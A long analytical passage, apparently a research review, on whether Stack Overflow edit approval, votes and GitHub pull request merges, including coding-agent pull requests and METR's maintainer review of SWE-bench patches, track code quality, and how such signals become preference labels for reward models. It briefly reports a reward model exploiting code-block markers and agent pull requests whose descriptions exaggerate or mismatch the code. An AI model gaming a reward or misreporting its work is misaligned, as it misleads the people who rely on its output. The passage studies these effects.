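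The researchers submitted 80 of the useful changes in 57 pull requests. Maintainers accepted 19 changes (23.75%), either directly or by making an equivalent fix themselves. Eight of the 19 were in one of two pull requests to Bouncy Castle, whose maintainer rejected the other. The rate is low mainly because 37 pull requests were still awaiting review and three were under review. Of the 17 pull requests with a decision, maintainers had accepted 12 (71%, own calculation) and closed five without adopting them, though maintainers may answer sooner when they like a change.

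These acceptances show that some Stack Overflow edits improve code, including edits that would score worse on complexity metrics. They can't show how common such edits are, because the researchers discarded half of the matches as useless before maintainers saw any of them.

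## What Stack Overflow reviewers respond to

Testing whether approval tracks quality requires comparing accepted edits with rejected ones. Stack Overflow's public data dump doesn't include rejected suggestions, but Shanto and colleagues retrieved them from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, which anyone can query online. They collected suggested edits to questions and answers from 2011 to May 2023, and excluded 147,453 that failed only because somebody else had changed the post first. Of the remaining 3,888,805 suggestions, 84.33% were approved.

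*How Do Users Revise Answers on Technical Q&A Websites?* (Wang, Chen and Hassan, 2018) found that only 9% of revisions to Stack Overflow answers went through review. Most of the edited Python code that Mondal and Roy measured was therefore probably never seen by a reviewer.

### What separates approved edits from rejected ones

Shanto and colleagues compared approved and rejected edits on 35 features covering the post, its history, the size of the change, the readability of the prose and the editor's past. All 35 differences were statistically significant, as almost any difference would be with millions of edits, but 24 were negligible in size by the usual thresholds for Cliff's delta (this report's count).

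| Feature | Approved | Rejected | Size of delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor's past acceptance rate (mean) | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Editor's earlier approved edits (median) | 19 | 4 | 0.31 |
| Editor's reputation (median) | 611 | 308 | 0.28 |
| Score of the post (mean) | 10.6 | 40.3 | 0.20 |
| Characters changed (median) | 16 | 27 | 0.15 |
| Lines of code changed (mean) | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Change in Flesch Reading Ease (mean) | 2.41 | 1.13 | 0.01 |

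The editor's past acceptance rate separates approved from rejected edits best, but part of the gap comes from first-time editors. The researchers set both the acceptance and rejection rates of these newcomers to zero, which gave them the same acceptance rate as someone whose every suggestion had been rejected. For everyone else the two rates add up to 1, so the average sum across all edits is the share made by people with a record. That share was 82% for approved edits and 63% for rejected ones. Among editors with a record, the average past acceptance rate was 0.88 for approved edits and 0.80 for rejected ones, a much smaller gap than the one in the table. The same figures imply that about 72% of first suggestions were approved, against 88% of later ones (own calculations).

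None of the 35 features measures whether code is correct, secure or fast, so the comparison can't show whether reviewers noticed any of these. The readability features come from eight formulas designed for prose, and none had a delta above 0.03.

The small delta for lines of code may be partly a measurement problem. The researchers counted no lines of code in the median post, whereas 83% of the edited Python answers in Mondal and Roy's sample had code in both versions (own calculation). Python answers aren't typical of all posts, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the count missed a good deal of code. Most suggestions probably still leave code alone, since half of the approved ones changed 16 characters or fewer.

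Shanto and colleagues also tested how well models could predict the decisions. They gave three general-purpose language models from 2024 the text and code before and after each edit, along with the editor's comment. On a sample of 250 approved and 250 rejected edits, they identified only 24% to 31% of the rejected ones. A model trained on the 35 features identified 68%. The researchers attribute the gap to the editor's history, which the language models didn't have. But the feature model was also trained on 100,000 past decisions, while the language models were given no examples.

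Another test in the paper is fairer because both models were trained on past decisions. One was given only a numerical summary of the changed text, and it flagged 59.1% of rejected edits and 36.8% of all edits. The feature model flagged 71.8% of rejected edits and 39.6% of all edits. Random flagging would catch the same share of rejected edits as of all edits, so the content of an edit clearly affects whether it is rejected. Knowing who made the edit, and where, improves the prediction.

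### The reasons for rejection

Two of the researchers read 690 randomly chosen rejected edit suggestions and gave each one a main reason for rejection. They worked mostly from the changes themselves, so the labels record what they thought was wrong with an edit, which may differ from the reviewers' reasons. Their 17 categories fall into the broader groups below.

| Problem with the edit | Edits | Share |
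|---|---|---|
| Changed only formatting | 248 | 35.9% |
| Changed wording or grammar to little benefit | 115 | 16.7% |
| Added a question, comment, status note or alternative solution | 137 | 19.9% |
| Added spam, self-promotion, nonsense or abuse, or defaced the post | 90 | 13.0% |
| Changed code without clear benefit | 37 | 5.4% |
| Removed essential content | 24 | 3.5% |
| Made an invalid correction | 13 | 1.9% |
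| Broke the syntax of code | 12 | 1.7% |
| Other | 14 | 2.0% |

The first two rows make up 52.61% of the sample. These edits did little harm, but the reviewers evidently thought they weren't worth making.

Shanto and colleagues write in their introduction that 25.51% of rejected edits "introduce incorrect and harmful changes", but this figure is a poor measure of how much bad code reviewers catch. About half of it is spam, nonsense and abuse. It also includes the 37 pointless code changes, even though the researchers' example of one is renaming a loop variable from `i` to `index`. Invalid corrections and broken syntax come to 25 edits, or 3.6%, and some of these concern prose. The example of an invalid correction is a clumsy attempt to fix the grammar and capitalization in a question about web page tables. No category covers insecure or slow code.

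The sample contains only rejected edits, so we can't conclude from this that reviewers let bad code through. If the 3.6% rate holds for all rejected suggestions, reviewers rejected about 22,000 edits with an invalid correction or broken syntax. If they also approved 2,000 such edits, they caught 92% of all such edits. If they approved 200,000, they caught only 10%, even though such edits would make up 6% of everything they approved (own calculations). The 690 labels would be the same in both cases. To distinguish between them, somebody would have to label a random sample of approved edits in the same way, preferably after running the code.

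Shanto and colleagues assume that approved edits are generally better than rejected ones. They acknowledge that reviewers make mistakes, but expect few because the site has strict guidelines and several people review each edit. The assumption is reasonable for a tool that predicts reviewers' decisions, but it isn't evidence that those decisions are right.

### Rollbacks and the people who notice broken code

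A *rollback* undoes one or more edits that have already gone live by restoring an earlier version of the post. It can undo changes by the post's author and by high-reputation users, which don't go through the review queue. Rollbacks are rare. Mondal, Uddin and Roy (2022), in *Automatic Prediction of Rejected Edits in Stack Overflow*, counted 116,473 up to September 2019, or about one for every 228 edits that stood (own calculation).

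Researchers in one study classified 764 rolled-back edits to questions and answers, allowing more than one reason for each. The most common problem was adding text of little value or removing text that mattered (29.2%), followed by unwanted text formatting (20.5%). Incorrect code changes accounted for 7.6%. Wang and colleagues had earlier classified 369 cases in which an answer's author rolled back someone else's edit, and incorrect code changes accounted for 17.4% there.

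Wrong code therefore appears to be a more common reason for rollbacks than for rejections in the queue. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the studies used different categories and mixes of posts. Still, an author who knows what the code was meant to do is well placed to notice that an edit broke it. One author in Wang and colleagues' sample restored the original because the latest edit "actually renders my code incorrect".

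People who try to use an answer may also notice faults and comment on them. Tang and Nadi (2020), in *On Using Stack Overflow Comment-Edit Pairs to Recommend Code Maintenance Changes*, matched comments to later edits that added or removed code named in the comment. They confirmed 1,482 matches by hand, and 34% of these involved a comment about an error. Because the sample includes only edits matched to comments about code, this isn't the share of all edits that fix errors. The matches do show that some corrections start with a reader explaining what is wrong, a detail that an approval vote doesn't record.

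Mondal and colleagues used their rollback data to build EditEx, a browser tool that warns editors when a change is likely to be rejected. As in the review queue, the editor's standing was the best predictor of rejection. Editors' median reputation was 7,660 for edits that stood and 3,428 for edits that users rolled back. Users were also more likely to roll back edits that made large changes to code. EditEx can warn about greetings or signatures, but it can't identify an incorrect code change.

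The trial of EditEx, though designed to test the tool, also shows how reviewers respond to different edits. Twenty people submitted real suggestions to Stack Overflow, ten with the tool and ten without. The researchers gave them a list of tasks likely to lead to rejection, such as adding a greeting, a thank-you or a signature, reformatting text, or deleting a passage. Reviewers rejected 48 of the 60 edits that the group without EditEx made for these tasks (80%, own calculation) and six of that group's 23 ordinary edits (26%). The sample is small, but reviewers clearly respond to obvious breaches of house style.

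The overall rejection rate was 16% with EditEx and 65% without it. Most of that difference comes from people following the tool's prompts to leave out what they had been asked to add. On ordinary edits, the rates were 14% with EditEx and 26% without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance because the comparison group had only 23 edits (own calculation). Editors can evidently raise their acceptance rate a lot without writing better code.

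### Badges reward the number of edits

Stack Overflow awards editing badges based on how many posts a user edits, regardless of how good the edits are. The Strunk & White badge requires edits to 80 posts and Copy Editor requires 500. Wang and colleagues studied 3,871,966 revisions of answers up to March 2017 to see what users do to earn these badges.

On ordinary days when they edited, badge-holders made a median of one revision. The median was four on the day they earned Strunk & White and ten on the day they earned Copy Editor. About a quarter of badge-holders made no more revisions after their first editing badge. These figures fit the idea that people hurry to reach a target and then lose interest, but the comparison exaggerates the effect because someone who edits in bursts is likely to edit their 500th post during one, whether or not they care about the badge. Gal, a researcher at Ben-Gurion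 University, found that badges affect different types of user differently and make no difference to some significant contributors.

The content of the edits changes more clearly as people make more of them in a day. On days with fewer than ten revisions, the median revision added or deleted 147 characters, and 35.5% of revisions changed only text. On days with at least 100, the median was 17 characters, and 82.5% changed only text. People who want a high count have good reason to fix spelling mistakes rather than bugs, because a bug takes longer to understand and fixing it counts the same.

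Revisions on busy days are also rolled back more often. An author rolled back about 0.2% of revisions from days when the editor made only one, compared with 1.2% from days when the editor made more than 50. These rates may compare different kinds of editor, so the researchers also compared the same users on different days. Users made an average of 3.6 revisions on days when at least one was rolled back and 2.5 on other days. But a day with more revisions has more chances to include a rollback, so we would expect that difference even if every revision carried the same risk.

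The evidence linking badges to bad edits is indirect. Wang and colleagues show that badge days tend to be busy and that revisions on busy days are rolled back more often, but they don't report the rollback rate for edits that earned a badge. Almost 99% of revisions survived even on the busiest days. Rollback data can't show whether they survived because they were good or because nobody checked such small changes.

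### How Stack Overflow tests its reviewers

Reviewing earns badges too. To catch people who click Approve without reading, Stack Overflow uses *review audits*, fake or already settled items that it mixes into the queues. For suggested edits, a program inserts random words into a real post using a Markov chain, which picks each word based on the words before it. The result can look plausible at a glance but makes no sense. A reviewer who approves it gets a warning, and repeated failures can lead to a suspension of a few days or longer.

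Very little is known about how well edit audits work, because only moderators and company staff can see the full results. Users on Server Fault have complained that the audits are easy to spot because they load slowly and have nonsense phrases in the title. A reviewer who knows these signs can pass every audit and still approve real edits without reading them.

Audits in some other queues have the opposite problem, because the expected answer may be wrong. The system uses old posts and treats a post as good if, for example, it has many upvotes and no downvotes, even though visitors sometimes upvote poor posts. Chris S, a Server Fault moderator, wrote that most audits had high pass rates but that reviewers failed more than half of them in some areas. He added that many of the failed cases could reasonably have been judged either way. He was writing about audits of low-quality posts and gave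 no failure rate for suggested edits.

A perfect score on the edit audits would show only that a reviewer can recognise nonsense. Testing code review would require planted edits that read well but contain a known fault, such as a loop that stops one item early or a database query built from raw user input. The proportion of these edits that reviewers approved would estimate their false positive rate, which is missing from all the studies above.

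### Votes on answers

Voters are a much larger group than reviewers, and nobody asks them to follow guidelines. They seem to reward edited posts. Shanto and colleagues cite a five-year study by Li and co-authors in which each substantive edit by another user increased positive votes by 119% for answers and 181% for questions. This isn't strong evidence that edits improve code, because people also vote for answers that are clear or that happen to address a common problem. Wang and colleagues measured quality by rollbacks rather than votes for a similar reason.

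Two studies have compared votes with the reliability of the code itself. In 2018 Tianyi Zhang and four co-authors identified common ways of using Java libraries in GitHub projects, then checked 217,818 Stack Overflow posts for departures from them. They found potential misuse in 31% of the posts, such as a missing check that could lead to a crash. Posts that had upvotes, or that the asker had accepted, were not necessarily more reliable than the rest. A departure from common practice isn't always a bug, but if voters were noticing this kind of fault, upvoted posts should still have had fewer departures.

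In 2019 Mengsu Chen and four co-authors compared secure and insecure answers to questions about Java security. The insecure answers had a higher average score, 14 versus 5. This doesn't show that voters prefer insecure code, because older answers have had more time to collect votes, and some probably recommend methods that seemed acceptable at the time. A few very popular answers can also raise an average a lot. Whatever the reason, somebody choosing an answer to copy today can't rely on a high score to find the safer code.

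### A defence of the reviewers

It's unfair to criticise reviewers for not doing a job they weren't given. According to *SOE review queues*, a manual for Stack Overflow's Enterprise product, reviewers should approve edits that they feel improve a post. They may reject edits that are too minor, are vandalism, depart radically from the author's intent, copy from elsewhere, or are invalid, for instance because they should have been comments. Stack Overflow also advises Enterprise reviewers to skip posts outside their expertise. The rejections that Shanto and colleagues labelled match this list well, as do most of the reasons that owners and reviewers gave for turning down Zhang and colleagues' C and C++ repairs.

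Checking code properly would also take a lot of time. If two reviewers had each spent five minutes running code for every suggestion in the dataset, the work would have taken about 650,000 volunteer hours (own calculation). Most of that time would have been wasted, because the typical suggestion changes a few words. It therefore makes sense for reviewers to rely on an editor's record, which is informative and quick to check. A reviewer with ten minutes would do better to check a newcomer's rewrite of a popular answer than another spelling correction from an editor whose first 49 were fine.

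We don't know whether reviewers use the record this way. People with good records may simply make better edits, which reviewers would approve without knowing who wrote them. Shanto and colleagues worry about bias against newcomers, and say that separating bias from real differences in quality would take a controlled study or a natural experiment. The pattern also didn't hold in a study of Wikipedia by Halfaker, Kittur and colleagues, which found little evidence that experience helps contributors avoid rejection. The work of more experienced contributors was in fact more likely to be rejected.

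The main weakness of this defence is that an editor's record consists of earlier approvals. It is a good guide to what reviewers already check, such as sensible formatting and staying on topic. If reviewers rarely test code, an editor who writes tidy but insecure examples can build up an excellent record, and reviewers who rely on that record will approve the next insecure example more readily.

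## Whether pull request merge tracks code quality

A contributor opens a *pull request* by changing a separate copy of a project's code and asking the *maintainers*, who are responsible for the project, to merge the change into the main version. GitHub shows the maintainers every added and deleted line, and they can comment, ask for changes, merge the pull request or close it.

Approval should be most likely to track measured code quality when maintainers merge pull requests. Maintainers have more reason than Stack Overflow reviewers to judge code correctly, because they have to fix the bugs they merge, whereas someone who approves a broken example on Stack Overflow will probably never hear about it. Maintainers also usually know the surrounding code, and many projects run automated tests on a pull request before anyone looks at it.

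### Analyser warnings in 28 Java projects

Lenarduzzi, Nikkola and colleagues (2019), in *Does Code Quality Affect Pull Request Acceptance?*, collected 36,344 pull requests to 28 Java projects, most of them run by the Apache Software Foundation. Maintainers had accepted 53% of the pull requests. The researchers ran PMD, a static analyser, with its default rules and counted the warnings that each pull request introduced. They trained eight kinds of classifier, separately for each project, to predict acceptance from those counts.

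The researchers scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random accepted pull request above a random rejected one, so guessing gives 50%. The average scores ranged from 49.8% to 51.3%. Sorting the warnings by severity didn't help, nor did pooling all the projects into one dataset. They concluded that code quality does not influence acceptance at all.

In the researchers' counts, however, maintainers accepted 48.5% of the pull requests with at least one warning and 60.8% of those with none (own calculation). The chi-squared statistic for these counts is about 520, far too large to be due to chance (own calculation). The researchers take a chi-squared result of 0.12 as a sign that warnings and acceptance are independent, but 0.12 is the effect size, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

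The difference may still have nothing to do with quality. Longer changes collect more warnings and give a maintainer more to object to. Projects also vary widely in both warnings and acceptance rates. Apache Phoenix had about 1,060 warnings per pull request and accepted 10% of its pull requests, while Apache Guacamole had 19 and accepted 92% (warnings per pull request are own calculations). Such differences between projects can create a gap in the combined counts even if no maintainer looks at the warnings.

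The null result is also hard to interpret because some of the code counted as rejected may have been accepted. A maintainer can copy a change into the project by hand and close the pull request, and the researchers acknowledge that their method could miss this. Netty, Hibernate ORM, Spring Framework and Spring Boot supplied 59% of all rejections (own calculation), with acceptance rates between 8% and 16%. If maintainers of those four projects routinely copied changes in by hand, a large share of the "rejected" code was accepted.

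Four rules produced 61% of the warnings (own calculation). One flags missing comments, two flag variables that never change but aren't marked `final`, and the fourth flags method calls on objects obtained from other objects. A good maintainer could ignore all four. The study is decent evidence that maintainers don't enforce PMD's default rules, but it provides little evidence about whether they notice bugs or security holes.

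### What reviewers comment on

Review comments show more directly what maintainers notice. Beller and co-authors classified more than 1,400 changes that reviewers had prompted in two open-source projects. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), 75% of the changes concerned maintainability, such as naming and structure, and 25% concerned what the code does. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the research, reports that about 1% of review comments concern security.

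These shares cover only the problems reviewers raise, so we can't use them to estimate how much reviewers miss. A 75% share is about right if most of the problems in submitted code are maintainability problems, and tests will already have removed some functional faults before review. Effort probably matters too, because a reviewer can spot a bad variable name from the changed lines alone but usually has to understand how the change interacts with the rest of the program to find a logic error.

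In a survey described in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025), practitioners ranked comments on functional defects, validation and logic among the most useful, and comments on documentation and code organisation lower, so developers do not prefer comments about naming. Reviewers don't reliably focus on the riskiest code either. The *Roadmap* survey also reports that files with past or future defects often get less rigorous review than clean ones.

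Many pull requests get no written review. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites studies in which 64.7% of pull requests had no comments and 18% had only some version of "looks good to me". A maintainer who left no comments may have read every line, but the record doesn't show whether they did.

### Who merges code from agents

A *coding agent* is a language-model system that can edit a project's files, run commands and open a pull request. Most research on what happens to these requests uses AIDev, a public dataset of agent pull requests on GitHub. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced the dataset with 456,535 pull requests, and a later version holds 2.7 million.

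Maintainers merge most agent pull requests that reach a decision. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counts 6,774 merged out of 11,048 closed in projects with at least 500 stars, or 61% (own calculation). That rate is lower than the rate for human contributors to the same popular projects, according to the literature review in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). The overall rate depends heavily on the mix of agents. OpenAI's Codex opened 49.6% of the 71,677 pull requests in the sample used by *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026), so its merge rate strongly affects any average.

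A bigger problem is that the person who merges a pull request is often the one who opened it. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 agent pull requests intended to make software faster. People who ran Codex, Cursor or Claude Code usually opened the pull request under their own account and then merged it themselves. These self-merges make up 306 of the 625 merged pull requests, or 49% (own calculation). About two thirds of the self-merges took less than an hour, and 97% of those fast merges have no human comments.

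One such fix was meant to stop an audio player from recomputing its frequency display each time the user zoomed. The project's owner merged the pull request four minutes after opening it. The new code checks whether it has already processed the current audio, but never records that it has, so it still recomputes the display every time. Merging one's own pull request this quickly is more like a user keeping a model's output than a maintainer reviewing a stranger's work.

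Closed requests are just as mixed, because many contain code that nobody judged to be bad. This will shrink any quality gap between merged and rejected work. Qi and colleagues found no stated reason in 61% of the rejections, and the agent Devin closed 37 of the requests under its own inactivity rule. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) labelled 600 rejected agent pull requests and found that reviewers had most often abandoned them. Problems with the code accounted for 22%, and plainly incorrect implementations for 3%. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), which covers Claude Code, technical shortcomings explain only 4.4% of rejections.

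### Merged and rejected agent code compared

Three studies compare merged and rejected pull requests by using analysis tools or running the code. Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *The Quiet Contributions*, took 4,762 agent pull requests to Python projects that people had merged or closed without comment, and measured each project before and after the change. For rejected pull requests, they merged the changes into local copies to measure the effect they would have had. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, scanned 675 security-related pull requests with Semgrep, a static analyser that looks for security weaknesses. Qi and colleagues rebuilt some of the performance fixes and timed them.

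| Study | What the researchers counted | Merged | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenarduzzi and colleagues | At least one PMD warning | 55.2% | 67.0% |
| Hasan and colleagues, Codex only | More Pylint issues after the change | 29.8% | 46.6% |
| Rabbi and colleagues | At least one new Semgrep finding | 14.4% | 13.2% |
| Qi and colleagues | Claimed speed-up held when re-run | 18 of 30 | 6 of 23 |

The percentages for Lenarduzzi and colleagues and for Rabbi and colleagues are own calculations from the published counts.

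In the Codex changes, which make up nearly all of Hasan and colleagues' sample, Pylint, a general-purpose Python analyser, found added issues much more often in rejected changes than in accepted ones. With about 200 rejections, the gap is too large to put down to chance. Hasan and colleagues understate this result when they conclude that the two groups are too similar to explain the decisions. Still, people merged about 93% of the Codex changes that added issues, only slightly less than the 97% for those that added none (own calculations). The comparison also doesn't adjust for size, so rejected changes may have added issues more often partly because they were longer.

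Semgrep's findings don't distinguish merged from rejected security changes. The requester's past success rate and the project's overall merge rate both strongly predicted acceptance, and pull requests that included test code were less likely to be accepted. Reviewers seem to act on the security problems they notice. In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026), security was a review theme in 5.59% of rejected pull requests and 3.05% of accepted ones. Rabbi and colleagues' result suggests that reviewers notice different problems from the ones Semgrep flags, though Semgrep also raises false alarms.

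The merged and rejected samples aren't comparable, so the performance result supports approval less than it appears to. Qi and colleagues chose rejected fixes that came with a measurement and merged fixes that changed a test, and they timed the merged ones more carefully and by a different rule. Of the 30 merged fixes, 18 achieved the claimed speedup, three were faster but fell short of the claim, and nine gave no significant gain or slowed the program down. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover. The researchers picked fixes that were practical to rebuild, so these figures aren't estimates for merged performance fixes in general.

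Maintainers could hardly have known about many of these failures, because reliable timing takes repeated runs under controlled conditions. They also asked for a measurement in only 3% of the rejected pull requests, and fixes that came with tests or benchmarks were no more likely to succeed. The best predictor of acceptance was the share of earlier agent pull requests that the project had merged. Acceptance rose from 33% in projects that had merged few of them to 84% in projects that had merged nearly all.

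The content of a change still matters for whether it is merged. Qi and colleagues showed a Claude Opus model 40 pairs of fixes without revealing which had been merged. Each pair contained one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same project. The model chose the merged fix in 33 pairs. It tended to favour fixes that replaced existing code over those that added new mechanisms, and fixes whose descriptions didn't exaggerate. The best simple measurement, the share of changed lines that were deletions, identified the merged fix in only 24 pairs.

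Maintainers' decisions therefore reflect something about the code that the usual metrics miss. This could be real maintainability or a preference for tidy changes that people and language models share. Accurate descriptions also matter. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) reports that maintainers accepted 28.3% of pull requests whose description didn't match the code, compared with 80.0% of the rest.

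### What happens after the merge

How often code later needs repair would be a better test of its quality than analyser warnings. But repairs can't show whether rejecting code was right, because rejected code never enters the project and so is never repaired. Researchers have instead compared merged agent code with human code.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed every added line in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and classified the later commits that changed or removed it. Agent lines needed corrective work at a 49% higher rate than human lines. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human ones. The estimated rate of reverts, in which a later commit undoes the change, was 42% higher for agent code, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true rate could be lower than for human code. Agent commits also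 introduced 1.14 times as many Semgrep findings per line as human commits, and 1.51 times as many serious ones.

However, agent code doesn't seem to be disposable. Later commits changed agent and human lines at similar rates overall. *Will It Survive?* (2026), which followed 648,959 lines in 215 projects, also reports that agent code isn't modified sooner than human code. Merged agent code evidently contains somewhat more bugs than merged human code, either because maintainers let more through or because agent code had more to begin with.

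Xia and Miller found that in projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review, later commits changed agent-written lines faster relative to human-written ones. Each extra 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges went with about a 6% increase in this relative rate. This is weak evidence that review catches problems, because the estimate was barely significant, the measure counts all later changes rather than just bug fixes, and projects that skip review probably differ in other ways.

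*Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) used SonarQube to measure code quality at the time of merging in 1,210 merged Python bug fixes written by agents. Of these, 190 (15.7%, own calculation) added at least one new issue. Most of the issues were code smells, but 23 were function calls with the wrong number of arguments, which can crash a program. The study shows that merged fixes can carry visible faults, but without a comparison group of rejected or human-written fixes, it can't show how well maintainers filter out faulty fixes.

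### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

The studies so far looked at what tools can find that maintainers miss. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead looked at what maintainers find that tests miss. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues, and an agent solves one if its patch passes a set of hidden tests. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from AI.

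The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68%. Some of the rejections were a matter of taste, since the maintainers rated about 85% of these patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. To adjust for the rejections, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If a model passes the tests on 70% of issues and maintainers would merge its patch on 34%, the raw gap is 36 points. The adjustment raises the merge rate to 50% and narrows the gap to 20 points.

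On average, the models' test scores were 24 points higher than their adjusted merge rates and 35 points higher than their unadjusted ones. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after adjusting for how strictly they judged human work. The gap appeared in all three projects.

Maintainers rejected patches mainly because they didn't properly fix the issue, broke other code, or were too low in quality, for instance because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor but also produced more patches that maintainers thought didn't work. With Claude Opus 4, many failures shifted from failed tests to code quality alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement was mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was noticeably worse than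 that of the Anthropic models.

The quality objections are solid evidence that people see things tests miss, because tests of behaviour don't measure whether code is verbose or unconventional. *Needle in the Repo* (2026) offers similar evidence without relying on maintainers' opinions. In that benchmark, 13.3% of 483 results passed the functional tests but failed a separate check for maintainability. The functional objections are less certain. METR doesn't report writing new tests to confirm that the patches were broken, so some of them may have worked.

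The review conditions were artificial and could have biased the results for or against the agents. Maintainers couldn't run the project's automated checks, which may have made them more cautious, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. METR says better prompting might fix many of the problems. The newest model dates from September 2025, so the gap may be quite different for the agents of late 2026.

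If current maintainers reject about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects merged, a single accept or reject decision is a noisy measure of quality, even when an expert makes it.

### Why the results might differ from Stack Overflow's

For both pull requests and Stack Overflow edits, approval seems at best weakly related to analyser warnings, and the contributor's standing predicts it better. Qi and colleagues cite a 2014 study of 659,501 pull requests in which a contributor's earlier interactions with the project and social ties to its maintainers raised acceptance more than including tests did. A good record also helps Stack Overflow editors get their edits approved.

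Maintainers clearly say more about whether code works than Stack Overflow reviewers do. Functional problems prompted a quarter of the review changes that Beller and co-authors classified, and METR's maintainers often objected that a patch didn't fix the issue. In Shanto and colleagues' sample of rejected Stack Overflow edits, only 3.6% had an invalid correction or broken syntax. The measures aren't the same, but we'd expect the contrast because maintainers have the whole program and a stated problem to solve, while a Stack Overflow reviewer often has a fragment that won't run without the asker's files.

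How carefully people review may matter more than the platform they use. METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly, and asked them to give reasons for their decision on every patch. Merging your own agent's work within minutes is much closer to approving a spelling correction. Pooling careful and quick merges, as most of the AIDev studies do, would hide a strong link between careful review and quality.

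Automatic tests also make the changes that reach a maintainer more alike, because they catch the worst code early and the contributor either fixes it or gives up. Merged and rejected code can then get similar scores even though the process keeps out a lot of broken code. Stack Overflow has no such tests, so a fault that its reviewers miss appears on the page.

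## How revisions and votes become preference labels

A developer can build preference pairs from existing records instead of hiring raters. Many Stack Overflow questions have several answers with different vote totals, and the site's revision histories hold earlier and later versions of the same answer. GitHub keeps the code from before and after every *commit*, a saved set of changes with a short message describing them. The developer then only needs a rule for deciding which of two items to label as better. Common rules are to choose the answer with more votes or the later version of a revised text.

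### Preferring the answer with more votes

Researchers at Anthropic used votes this way in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They wanted a reward model to learn from cheap public data first, so that it would need fewer expensive human comparisons later. For Stack Exchange, the network of sites that includes Stack Overflow, they gave each answer a score:

$$s = \text{round}\big(\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})\big) + a$$

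Here $a$ is 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer, and 0 otherwise. Answers with a negative vote total scored -1. The researchers then sampled two differently scored answers to the same question and labelled the higher-scoring one as better. They skipped questions where every answer had the same score. This gave them 5.8 million training pairs.

Because of the logarithm, small differences in votes matter only when there are few votes. An answer with one upvote scores 1 and an answer with two scores 2, so a single reader can decide which ranks higher. Answers with 100 and 120 upvotes both score 7, so they can't form a pair unless the asker accepted one of them. Acceptance raises the score about as much as doubling the votes (own calculations).

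The researchers added pairs from Reddit and Wikipedia, and found that this early training helped larger models learn later from small sets of comparisons. They evaluated the models on summaries, common-sense completions and ethical judgements, so the results don't show that training on votes teaches a model to recognise good code. To build pairs for code correctness, the same team had models write Python functions, ran the tests from the original GitHub projects, and paired functions that passed with functions that failed, without using votes.

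They also found that training on the comparisons alone often made the model perform worse than skipping this stage. They suspected it was learning trivial features, such as the length of a text or how often certain words appear. The problem went away when they also trained the model to predict the text of the better item in each pair.

In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, used Stack Exchange votes to train StackLLaMA, a question-answering version of Meta's LLaMA model. Its dataset, *StackExchange Paired*, puts the higher-rated answer first in each pair and includes at most ten pairs per question. Without that limit, a question with ten answers could supply 45 pairs. According to Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, the company trained the reward model on 100,000 pairs and kept another 50,000 for testing.

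Nobody made these comparisons directly. A voter approves of one answer, perhaps without reading the others, and older answers have had longer to collect votes. A developer can reduce the age problem by keeping only pairs in which the newer answer has more votes, but this discards many pairs and wouldn't help where voters missed a fault. Voters can also reward an answer's appearance. The guide *StackLlama* reports that answers containing code blocks usually ranked high, and that the trained model sometimes exploited this by writing little except the marks that open and close a code block.

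### Preferring the later version

The Anthropic team used Wikipedia's edit history more selectively. They took only edits that editors had described in a comment as reverting suspected vandalism, and labelled the later, restored text as better than the vandalised text. This produced 1.4 million training pairs.

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, apply the idea to code much more broadly. They justify it by observing that software "iterates towards improvement", so code is often better after a change than before it. Their method, Commit-Instruct, uses a language model as a critic to turn each commit into a preference pair:

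1. The critic, Llama 3 70B, reads the commit message and both versions of the code, and explains what changed.
2. It answers yes or no to whether the change clearly improves the code. A "no" removes the commit.
3. For the remaining commits, it writes a request that both versions could answer, states a criterion on which the new version is better, and rewrites both versions to bring out the difference.

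The rewritten new version is always the preferred response. Liu and colleagues started with 22,469 Python commits, and the critic removed 8.1% of them, leaving 20,641 pairs.

The critic kept one commit in which a developer had replaced text such as `'application/pdf'` with named constants. It rated the new version easier to read and maintain, and generated a criterion about defining file formats in one place. It rejected another commit meant to let a package load when an optional component was missing. It labeled this change minor, though many developers would count preventing a crash as a clear improvement. It also did not flag a fault in the new code, which reads `e.message` from the error. In Python 3, errors don't have that attribute, so a missing component would still cause a crash. Removing the commit was probably right, but because of this fault rather than because the change was minor.

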